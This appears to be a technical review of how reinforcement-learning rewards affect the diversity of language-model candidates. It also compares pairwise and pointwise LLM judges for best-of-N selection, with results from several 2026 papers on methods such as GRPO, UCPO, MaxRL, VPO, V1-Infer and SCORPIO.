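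*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger disagreement between diversity and the best candidate's reward on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. One method had a reward-space diversity of 0.814 and a best@30 (the highest reward among 30 candidates) of 0.633, while another had a diversity of 0.587 and a best@30 of 0.832. The untrained model, prompted for several answers, had the highest diversity (0.855) but a best@30 of only 0.506; variety doesn't help a judge when the candidates are all poor.

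Even a policy's entropy, the randomness of its word choices, is an unreliable guide to the diversity of its candidates. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) compared plain GRPO with a version that adds an entropy bonus. The bonus lowered equation-level diversity from 0.182 to 0.154, although average pass@64 rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points on the three models they trained.

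### How right-or-wrong rewards lose diversity

With a right-or-wrong reward, training maximises the total probability that the policy gives to correct answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Lochab and colleagues point out that every policy that writes only correct answers reaches the objective's maximum, J = 1, whether it always writes the same solution or spreads its probability evenly over a hundred. The theorem holds for any algorithm that maximises this objective. It shows only that the objective permits a collapse onto one solution, while the push towards collapse comes from sampling.

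Suppose a problem has three correct approaches, which the policy uses 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. A group of eight contains, on average, 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8 candidates of each kind. GRPO gives every correct candidate the same advantage, so the most common approach receives four times as much reinforcement in total as the rarest. In 43% of groups the rarest approach doesn't appear at all, and it then tends to lose probability as the others gain. For two correct approaches y₁ and y₂, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change per update as

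$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} G\, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, G the group size and A⁺ the advantage of a correct candidate. The wider the gap, the faster it grows. An approach that has fallen to 1% appears in only about 8% of groups, so it has little chance of recovering. The drift stops when all the candidates in every group are correct, because A⁺ is then zero, but by that time one approach may already dominate.

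They tested this on a toy policy that chooses among 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with odds of 4:2:1, the most likely one took over in all five runs. When they started equally likely, one output still took over in every run, but which one varied by chance. In a language model, by contrast, different approaches share the same weights, so reinforcing one may also strengthen another.

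Although a policy that always solves a problem the same way has a pass@N of 100% on that problem, this collapse does harm on other problems, where the favoured approach fails and a discarded one would have worked. Lochab and colleagues prove a version of this for a change in conditions that disables s of n correct answers. An even distribution over the n answers keeps 1 − s/n of its probability on answers that still work, while every uneven distribution keeps less in its worst case.

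UCPO therefore shifts reinforcement towards correct candidates to which the policy assigns low probability. For three correct candidates with relative probabilities 4:2:1, the setting used in the paper multiplies their advantages by 0.89, 0.97 and 1.14, which leaves the total unchanged. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
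|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points with little loss in pass@1, except on the smallest model. The largest single gain, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition, is four problems out of 30. Another method, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, reached 83.1% on the second model, so the results are better evidence for encouraging diversity than for aiming for an even distribution. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it can't show whether GRPO lowered pass@64 or raised it less than UCPO did.

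Diversity does fall in a maze task from *Vector Policy Optimization*. The policy plans a route that collects gold and diamonds, avoids lava and reaches the exit. Its reward is the average of four scores, so it is pointwise but fractional. The untrained Qwen3-4B had a best@3 of 0.341 and a best@30 of 0.714. After GRPO, both were 0.432. The trained policy's candidates had become so alike that 27 more did not improve the best score, and the untrained model overtook it at five candidates.

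### What a pairwise judge could change

Win rates from a flawless judge that allows ties give the same advantages as right-or-wrong scores, so the same drift occurs. Comparisons can have a different effect when they replace graded scores or rank equally correct answers.

Replacing graded scores with win rates can help keep candidates diverse. In the earlier example with four scores, the second-best candidate had a negative advantage under scores and a positive one under win rates, so training on win rates reinforces two candidates instead of one.

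Ranking equally correct candidates can reduce diversity. Suppose all ten candidates in a group are correct, nine using approach A and one using approach B. A right-or-wrong reward gives them all an advantage of zero. A judge that always prefers A to B, and calls two As a tie, gives B a win rate of 0 and each A a win rate of 5/9, counting a tie as half a win. After standardising, B's advantage is −3 and each A's is +0.33. The rarer B becomes, the larger the penalty on each B. If the judge preferred B, the advantages would change sign and B would eventually replace A, so the policy ends up with one approach either way.

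A pointwise judge that always scored A slightly higher than B would produce exactly the same advantages as a pairwise judge that always preferred A. Diversity falls when a judge consistently prefers one of two equally good answers, especially when it can't declare a tie. That may be why Wu and colleagues saw slightly lower pass@3 when their judge ranked only successful attempts.

Judges can also have preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the policy writes these answers with probabilities a, b and c, their expected win rates against the policy's own answers are

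$$w_A = \tfrac{a}{2} + b, \qquad w_B = \tfrac{b}{2} + c, \qquad w_C = \tfrac{c}{2} + a$$

A policy that always wrote A would lose every comparison with one that always wrote C. The even mixture of A, B and C is the only policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and each of the three responses has a win rate of ½ against it. This mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) makes this kind of equilibrium the goal of training.

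Plain training on win rates doesn't necessarily reach the even mixture. If the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.625 for C, so training favours C. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does. The policy circles the equilibrium, and because each update has a finite size, the swings tend to grow. The algorithm needs something to damp them, such as a pull towards a fixed reference policy.

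Consistent preferences don't protect diversity. If the judge prefers A to both B and C, the only equilibrium is to write A every time. Even if A beats each of the others only 60% of the time, a policy that always writes A wins more than half its comparisons with any policy that sometimes writes something else. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model can't form cycles, so they always produce a single winner unless the top scores are equal. A penalty for drifting from the starting model would make the policy keep writing some of the alternatives, but Lochab and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both trained without one.

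### Scores and comparisons, with and without a diversity reward

Cao and colleagues measured diversity under both pointwise and pairwise judging when they trained small Qwen models to play characters in conversation, a task with no right answers. They added a diversity reward to the pairwise reward. To compute it, they split each group of responses into subgroups and measured how far each response's embedding was from its subgroup's average. The closest response received 0, the furthest received 1, and the others fell in between. If the responses in a subgroup were too similar, none of them received a diversity reward.

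The method changes two things, but the ablations separate their effects. The table combines the ablation results with the main results for Qwen2.5-3B. The style score measures how well responses fit the character.

| Training | Clusters | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 4.04 |
| Scores (GRPO) | 1.98 | 4.88 |
| Comparisons | 1.84 | 4.97 |
| Scores and diversity reward | 7.67 | 4.22 |
| Comparisons and diversity reward | 2.27 | 4.99 |

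Without the diversity reward, training with comparisons left 0.14 fewer clusters than training with scores, and both left far fewer than the untrained model had. The difference between the formats is too small to rank them, especially as the pairwise version also favours shorter winners and drops inconsistent verdicts, but the result gives no evidence that comparisons preserve diversity. Adding the diversity reward did help preserve it, raising the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27.

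The same diversity reward produced 7.67 clusters when combined with scores, a number Cao and colleagues call abnormally high, and the style score fell most of the way back to the untrained level. They conclude that the pairwise reward limits the effect of the diversity reward. The sizes of the two rewards may explain this. A comparison always gives the winner a much higher reward than the loser, but a judge's scores for similar responses may be nearly equal, in which case a diversity reward that ranges from 0 to 1 would account for most of the advantage. If so, scores might have worked just as well with a smaller weight on diversity.

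Cao and colleagues report that their full method produced 30% more clusters than GRPO on average. For the three models in the main results, the gains were 15%, 26% and 47%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, distinct-2 was lower with the full method (0.55) than with GRPO (0.63), so the policy expressed more varied content in more repetitive wording. Because role-play has no answer key, none of these figures shows whether more clusters would raise pass@N on mathematics or programming.

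### Rewarding rare successes

Some methods keep the right-or-wrong reward and change what training does with it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of the chance p of solving each problem, instead of p itself. The method, MaxRL, rests on the identity

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. The full sum weights each problem by 1/p, so a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time counts a hundred times as much as it does under the ordinary objective. A finite group of candidates can only approximate this weighting. With eight candidates, such a problem gets about seven times its ordinary weight, and this multiple approaches a hundred as the number of candidates grows.

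MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one candidate in eight is right, its advantage is +7 under MaxRL and +2.65 under GRPO. If seven are right, each correct candidate gets +0.14 under MaxRL and +0.38 under GRPO. The paper reports up to 20 times GRPO's test-time scaling efficiency on mathematics when a perfect verifier picks the answer.

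MaxRL moves effort from easy problems to hard ones. Within a problem, all correct candidates still get the same advantage, and any distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers maximizes log p. The theorem of Lochab and colleagues therefore applies to MaxRL too. MaxRL may raise pass@N by preserving rare successes on hard problems, but nothing in its objective keeps the model producing a second solution once it has found one that works.

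*SetPO* (2026) credits each candidate with the diversity that the group would lose without it, so rarer kinds of candidates receive more credit. The paper reports that this method maintains diversity and achieves higher accuracy than strong baselines on mathematical and combinatorial tasks.

Chen and colleagues object to this kind of leave-one-out credit. If two correct candidates use the same approach, the group loses little when either is removed, so both get low credit even though the approach is valuable. Their method, GCPO, instead calculates each candidate's Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. It then divides the group's original reward in proportion to these values. For two identical correct solutions and a third that is completely different, this gives rewards of about 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16 (with the method's scale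 constant set to 1). Leave-one-out credit would penalize the duplicates more, giving 0.81, 0.81 and 1.38.

Qwen3-4B averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with GCPO and 39.3% after GRPO. Replacing the Shapley value with leave-one-out credit lowered pass@16 from 66.5% to 64.1%. This comparison doesn't test *SetPO* itself, which measures diversity differently. GCPO gives wrong candidates no reward, so the policy can't gain reward by varying its wrong answers. But GCPO still divides by the standard deviation, so when all eight candidates are correct, small differences between their embeddings can become full-sized advantages. Training then discourages some correct answers because they resemble others.

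### Rewarding a set of answers

Many tasks have several criteria, such as the individual tests that a program must pass. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) uses these criteria to define which differences between answers are useful. The policy writes three answers in a single response, so each can depend on the earlier ones. The algorithm then draws random weights for the criteria and takes the highest weighted score among the three answers. It repeats this many times, and the average of these highest scores is the reward for the whole response.

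Suppose the possible answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.6) on two criteria. With equal weights, the balanced answer is best, at 0.6 against 0.5, so ordinary training would converge on it. Under VPO, a set that repeats the balanced answer gets a reward of 0.6, while a set of the two specialized answers, (1, 0) and (0, 1), gets 0.75. Adding the balanced answer to that set raises the reward to 0.76, so the best set of three contains all three answers. With room for only two, VPO would drop the balanced answer, even if the developer cared about both criteria equally. Training for diverse trade-offs can therefore lose the answer that is best under the developer's own weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that an optimal set doesn't lose that answer if it has room for every answer that is best under some range of weights.

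The comparison of methods uses best@30 under fixed weights. The Max@k column is for a method that trains directly for the highest reward in a group.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | MaxRL | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions over several paragraphs) | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.464 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA (chains of reasoning) | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
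| ToolRL (calling software tools) | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.846 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO did best among the trained policies on three tasks and nearly tied with Max@k on the fourth, but on the maze the untrained model beat every trained one. MaxRL's results were mixed, though its derivation assumes right-or-wrong rewards and the rewards here were fractional. Best@30 assumes a judge that always finds the best candidate, so the table measures how good the pools were but doesn't measure how easily a real judge could choose from them.

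VPO's extra scoring during training doesn't seem to explain its lead. On MuSiQue, GRPO with three times as many responses per question reached a best@3 of 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but VPO overtook it as the number of candidates grew. VPO needs criteria that conflict. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used five ratings of answer quality that rose and fell together, VPO did no better than the ordinary methods.

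### Training for the best of N

The most direct approach is to train for the score of the best of N candidates, but this normally requires N candidates per prompt during training. In experiments by Lochab and colleagues, one such method, which rewards pass@K, lowered pass@1 by 5 to 7 points relative to GRPO and raised pass@64 by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, use a small group of candidates to estimate the expected best score among a larger number, N. They assume the highest scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution. The expected best score is then roughly the average of the top quarter plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the multiple grows with N. Their method, TEA, derives advantages from this estimate, so only candidates in the top quarter can get positive advantages. The table shows reward-model scores after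 training with 64 candidates per prompt.

| Policy and training | One candidate | Best of 256 | Gain from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO without division | −1.13 | 13.27 | 14.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO with division | 0.45 | 14.21 | 13.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TEA | 0.58 | 14.75 | 14.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO without division | 13.20 | 22.64 | 9.44 |
| Qwen3-4B, TEA | 14.00 | 26.18 | 12.18 |

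On the Llama model, TEA improved a single candidate by 1.7 points over GRPO without division, and the best of 256 by 1.5. Answers got better overall, but the gap between one attempt and many didn't widen. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for much of that improvement. On Qwen3-4B, the gain grew from 0.8 points for one candidate to 3.5 for the best of 256, as it should with a method aimed at the upper tail. We can't tell from a wide spread of scores how many different approaches the candidates take.

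Li and colleagues used the same reward model for training and for these scores, so they also had DeepSeek-v4 Pro compare the selected answers in pairs. For the Llama model, with the best of 128 answers selected, it chose TEA's answer over that of GRPO without division on 60.8% of 250 prompts, and over that of GRPO with division on 54.4%. The second result could be due to chance.

### Diversity under selection and aggregation

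Singh and colleagues present pairwise judging as a way to scale up test-time compute "without loss of diversity". The phrase refers to a comparison with recursive self-aggregation, a test-time method in which the policy is already fixed, so it is not a finding about training.

In these experiments, recursive self-aggregation starts with 16 candidates. In each of ten rounds, the model writes 16 new candidates, each combining four from the previous set. On LiveCodeBench, pass@N fell with each round for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Aggregation can raise pass@1, but it discards or damages some rare correct answers.

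Suppose one of the 16 candidates is correct and each new answer draws on four of them, giving it a one in four chance of including the correct one. If the model keeps the correct solution a quarter of the time when it appears with three wrong ones, and never solves the problem independently, there is roughly a 36% chance that none of the 16 answers in the next round is correct.

A method that only selects doesn't change the pool of candidates, so it can't lower pass@N, whether it selects by pairwise judging, by pointwise judging or at random. The contrast is therefore a reason to prefer selection to aggregation, but not to prefer one judging format to the other.

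This is also not evidence about V1-PairRL, whose solver learns from right-or-wrong test results. That part of its objective rewards all correct programs equally, as ordinary GRPO does, but learning to judge could still change the variety of programs it writes because the solver and judge share weights.

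## Selection experiments in which the policy stays fixed

When every selection method chooses from the same pool of candidates, pass@N is the same for all of them. Any difference in selection accuracy then comes from the judging format, the prompt, the number of judging calls, or the rule that turns verdicts into a choice. By contrast, V1-PairRL's advantage over its pointwise counterpart could also have come from better candidates.

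### How V1-Infer chooses

Singh and colleagues use a selection method called V1-Infer, which needs no training. The policy generates N candidates and then compares them in pairs, with a budget of N, 2N or 3N judge calls. For 16 candidates, the largest budget is 48 calls, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 120.

In each call the judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10. If candidates i and j get ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, their comparison has the weight

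$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

where τ is a small positive number that gives ties a little weight. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate over the opponents it has met:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Singh and colleagues print these values in the reverse order, which would put the worst candidate first. Suppose a candidate wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7. Its plain win rate is ½, but the comparisons have weights of 6/9 and 1/9, so its weighted score is 0.86.

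The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, not their level. A program rated 3 that beats one rated 1 gets a score of 1, while a correct program whose only result so far is a 10–10 tie with another correct program gets ½. Early scores therefore depend heavily on which opponents a program is paired with, and the schedule has to correct for this.

The first phase of the schedule gives every candidate a minimum number of comparisons. It splits the pool into random pairs, then matches any candidate still below the minimum with opponents whose scores are close to its own. In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly sorts the pool by score and pairs near neighbours, preferring small score gaps and pairs that haven't been compared. The program rated 3 would soon be compared with the other high scorers and lose. When the budget runs out, the candidate with the highest score becomes the answer.

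Pairing near-equal candidates makes each comparison more informative under the Bradley–Terry model. If one candidate wins with probability p, the information a comparison gives about the gap between their scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for equal candidates and 0.045 for candidates whose scores differ by three, so the closer comparison is more than five times as informative. The argument assumes that the judge's errors follow the model. Buvanesh and colleagues dispute that pairing near-equals works better than random pairing with the same compute.

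### Results for pools of sixteen

The pointwise baseline rates each candidate once on the same scale and picks the highest-rated one. The table gives the gain in selection accuracy from using V1-Infer instead.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | +7.3 points (66.1% to 73.3%) | +6.7 points (39.4% to 46.1%) |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | +8.6 points | +4.3 points |
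| HMMT | +10.0 points | +6.7 points |

The gain for GPT-OSS-20B on CodeContests is 12 problems out of 165. The HMMT gains are only three and two problems out of 30. The pointwise judge made 16 calls per problem, while the tournament could make up to 48, so the table shows the effect of the whole procedure, not of the format alone.

Most of the benefit is on hard problems. On LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B has a pass@1 of 99.3% on easy problems, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On hard problems, V1-Infer with the largest budget raised accuracy from a pass@1 of 40.2% to 63.9%. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a random pick, so a pointwise judge would have achieved some of this gain.

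Two programming exercises illustrate how pointwise ratings fail. In the first, the program must assign elements to groups by divisibility, and four of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's sixteen programs were correct. The pointwise judge gave twelve programs a 10, so at least eight of those were wrong. Even if all four correct programs were among the twelve, a random tie-break would have picked a correct one only a third of the time. Pointwise judging picked a program that checks every group against every element and runs out of time on large inputs. V1-Infer instead picked a program that looks up the divisors of each group.

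In the second exercise, which had one correct program, ties were only part of the problem. The pointwise judge gave the correct program an 8 and a wrong one a 10. In the tournament, the correct program won its comparisons and finished with a score of 1.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote eight repairs for each issue and then judged them, seeing only the issue description and the changed lines of code. Pairwise selection resolved 33.3% of the issues, pointwise selection 28.3%, and taking the first repair 26.3%. Pointwise judging resolved only six more issues than no judging, and pairwise judging resolved another fifteen. Letting the judge run the code might narrow the difference between pairwise and pointwise selection, since tests would also reveal some of what a comparison shows about two repairs.

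### How much of the advantage comes from ties

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* examines ties on open-ended questions. The responses came from Llama models, the prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and the judge was GPT-5. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

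$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best candidates} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5 achieved a recovery of 21.0% over 5,000 prompts, with four candidates per prompt and pointwise scores from 0 to 100. At least two candidates tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice usually depended partly on chance. The scores' overall correlation with the reference ratings, which is the usual check, was a respectable 0.47, but the correlation within a single prompt was 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one of them. Lee and colleagues removed this prompt-specific constant by learning from differences between answers to the same prompt.

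Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses directly and compared its verdicts with the pointwise scores for the same pairs. The pairwise prompt allowed a tie.

| Measure | Pointwise scores | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

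In 3,662 of the pairs, the scores were equal although the reference ratings differed. When GPT-5 saw both responses, it named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. These figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad response that was easy to spot.

This result applies to a choice between two responses, which takes one comparison. Choosing among four requires a rule for combining up to six comparisons, and the same paper's evidence on that case conflicts. When GPT-4.1-mini judged all six pairs for 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% for its pointwise scores. In a pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 reached 68.6% with pairs and 79.8% with pointwise scores. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts favoured pairs, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but it used whatever comparisons were available, and almost none of the prompts had all six.

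The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. On 500 prompts with four candidates each, pointwise recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. A developer scoring with a weak judge may gain more from a better judge than from switching to a tournament.

### Errors that repetition removes and errors that it doesn't

A developer can also use extra calls to query the same judge again. To predict how much this helps, Buvanesh and colleagues split a judge's ranking error into two parts.

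Take one correct and one wrong candidate from a pool. Let Z be 1 if the wrong candidate's final score is at least as high as the correct one's, and 0 otherwise. The judge's verdicts vary from run to run, so Z varies too. Let p be the probability that Z is 1. Since Z is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and

$$p = E[Z] = E[Z^2] = \big(E[Z]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(Z) = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

A perfect judge would have Z = 0 every time, so p is the distance from the ideal, or bias, and p² is the squared bias. The second term, p(1 − p), is the variance, which measures how much the ordering changes between runs. Averaging both terms over every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate splits the whole pool's ranking error into squared bias and variance.

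The table shows two invented pairs before and after averaging nine ratings per candidate, assuming independent and normally distributed noise.

| Pair | Ratings averaged | Chance of a wrong ordering | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate rated higher on average | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| The same | 9 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Wrong candidate rated higher on average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
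| The same | 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

Averaging nearly eliminates the error on the first pair but increases it on the second. Over both pairs, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.05, while the average error stays at 0.50.

The definition of Z counts a tie as an error. If a pointwise judge always gives both the correct and the wrong candidate a 10, the pair's squared bias is 1, the maximum, even though breaking the tie at random would pick the correct candidate half the time. Some of the bias measured for pointwise judging may therefore come from persistent ties.

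Buvanesh and colleagues measured both terms for two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 candidates per problem and judged them itself. Their proposed selection method, SCORPIO, shuffles the pool, splits it into groups of four and has the model rate the candidates in each group together. It repeats this with new groups and averages each candidate's ratings.

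Between 10 and 20 rounds of SCORPIO, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. The variance shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. This rate makes sense if the unsettled pairs are those whose average ratings differ by less than the remaining noise, since that noise shrinks at the same rate. The squared bias fell at first, because averaging settled the order of pairs like the first one in the table, and then levelled off.

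After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would rise to 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds, based on extending the fitted curve for the variance. The estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that the bias stays at its 20-round level. But SCORPIO's selection accuracy had already levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

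### Judging one, two, four or eight candidates together

A different format might remove the bias if repetition doesn't. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B rate candidates alone and in random groups of two, four and eight on the HMMT and LiveCodeBench-v6 problems. Its ratings were more biased when it rated candidates alone than in groups. In an extreme case, the wrong HMMT candidate from the first section averaged 9.95 alone and 2.60 in groups of four.

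Larger groups also reduce the variance faster at the same cost. One round over 128 candidates takes 128 calls if the judge sees one candidate at a time, 64 with pairs, 32 with groups of four and 16 with groups of eight. Each call is longer, but the judge reads the problem and its instructions fewer times, so the same budget covers more rounds. However, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups on the programming problems, perhaps because eight programs are too many to compare at once. Buvanesh and colleagues chose groups of four.

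The limit also held for a stronger model. Gemini-3.1-Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench-2.1, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark described in the first section, and judged them in groups of four. Its selection accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. More rounds kept reducing the variance but not the bias. The judge read summaries of the attempts, so part of this bias may come from details that the summaries left out, which repeating the comparison can't recover.

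### Self-preference and order effects

Earlier studies found that language models tend to prefer their own output, and Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that this preference is one source of the remaining bias. In self-verification, though, every candidate comes from the same policy, so the preference does not change the ranking if it favours all of them equally. More harm probably comes from mistakes that the policy makes when writing an answer and then accepts when judging it.

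A different judge can help with those. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen3.5-4B's candidates, selection accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench-v6. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so independence explains at most part of the gain. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, had about the same squared bias as Qwen3.5-4B on the programming problems (0.17 against 0.18), but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, and each was right in roughly half of those cases. Combining such judges might correct mistakes that neither would correct by judging the same pair again.

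Order effects arise only when a judge sees several candidates together, so they are a drawback of the pairwise format. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, measured how often judges preferred the candidate shown first. The share ranged from 32% to 68% across tasks and models and was usually below half. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini instead tended to prefer the first candidate, so a correction that suits one judge may not suit another.

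Guan and Du have the judge compare each pair in both orders and choose a preference at random if the two verdicts disagree. SCORPIO's reshuffling should have a similar effect, because each candidate's position changes from round to round and a preference for one position averages out. Earlier research cited by Guan and Du found that order effects are strongest between responses of similar quality, and V1-Infer uses the second phase of its budget on those pairs.

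### Judges that did better with scores

Comparisons help only if the judge can make them reliably. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. For each instruction, the judges chose among up to 16 candidates written by one model. The instructions came from four benchmarks, 300 from each, and covered tasks including competition mathematics and instruction following. Rating the candidates one at a time worked better than comparing them in pairs or ranking the whole list. Pairwise comparison and list ranking sometimes gave worse results as the number of candidates grew.

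The order of the formats reversed on RewardBench2, where 13 small judges had to pick the best of four responses written by different models. Average accuracy was 17.3% for ratings, 19.7% for pairs and 21.0% for ranking the whole list. All three are below the 25% expected from random guessing, and OLMo 2 1B scored only 1.7% with pairs. Scores this low suggest that many outputs were tied or unusable, so the benchmark may partly test whether a small model can follow the judging instructions. Judges also differed widely. Qwen3-8B scored 32.2% with ratings and 24.8% with pairs, while Mistral 7B scored 7.9% with ratings and 27.3% with pairs.

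The best method in both tests, FLIP, proposed by Wang and colleagues, was also pointwise. Instead of rating a response, the judge reads it and guesses the instruction that produced it. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, so an off-topic answer gets a low score because it leads to the wrong guess. FLIP averaged 34.5% on RewardBench2, probably because small models are better at writing text than at judging it. The judge's task can evidently matter more than whether it sees a second candidate.

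Guan and Du found something similar with more capable judges. They compared three ways of choosing among eight candidates. In the first, the judge uses five prompts to check different aspects of each candidate, such as its logic or its facts, and approves or rejects it on each one. The candidate with the most approvals wins. The second is a knockout tournament in which the judge answers the same general question five times per match: which solution is better? The third, their own method APT, runs the same tournament but decides each match by a vote across the five aspect prompts. The table gives results for candidates from GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

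| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise approvals by aspect | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Pairwise, general question | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Pairwise by aspect (APT) | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

When both methods used the same aspects, pairwise comparisons beat pointwise approvals on all four tasks. But the general pairwise judge, which did not use aspects, did worse than the pointwise approvals on all four, and in nine of ten cases when a chess-strategy task and candidates from Gemini-3.1-Pro are included. Dividing the question into aspects therefore helped more than switching from pointwise to pairwise judging.

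The advantage of pairs over approvals should also be discounted somewhat. Five approvals can give only six different totals, so ties must be common, and APT makes 70 judge calls per problem, compared with 40 for approvals. On HMMT, APT's result with GPT-5.2 varied from 36.6% to 40.9% depending on the tournament's random draw, a spread larger than its 3-point lead over approvals.

Guan and Du also counted how often APT could have chosen better. With 16 candidates per problem, GPT-5.2's pool contained no correct answer for 57.0% of the HMMT problems, and APT missed an available correct answer on only 1.1%. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it missed one on 12.7%. Sixteen attempts at a multiple-choice question can include the right letter by luck, and a judge may then find no good reason in the reasoning to prefer it.

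### Whether finer scores would be enough

If pointwise judging fails mainly because of ties, a finer score, such as the average of several ratings, could replace most of the comparisons. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter pointwise judge that rates responses from 0 to 10 in half points. Its average result over five benchmarks rose from 77.4% with one rating to 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four. They note that the gains were clearest on the three benchmarks whose scoring makes no special provision for ties. On RewardBench2, where the judge chooses among four responses, averaging four ratings added 1.7 percentage points.

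The same judge also writes evaluation criteria from the question alone and applies them to every response. In a preliminary test with the larger model Qwen3-Max, shared criteria raised accuracy over direct scoring by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per question and by about 3 points on benchmarks with four or six. Shared criteria may thus provide part of the benefit of comparing responses, even though the judge doesn't see two together. The study doesn't test its judge in both pointwise and pairwise formats, so its results don't show how large that part is.

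Landesberg reports that on 500 Chatbot Arena prompts, averaging five scores per response instead of using one reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties improves selection only if the small differences in score reflect differences in quality.

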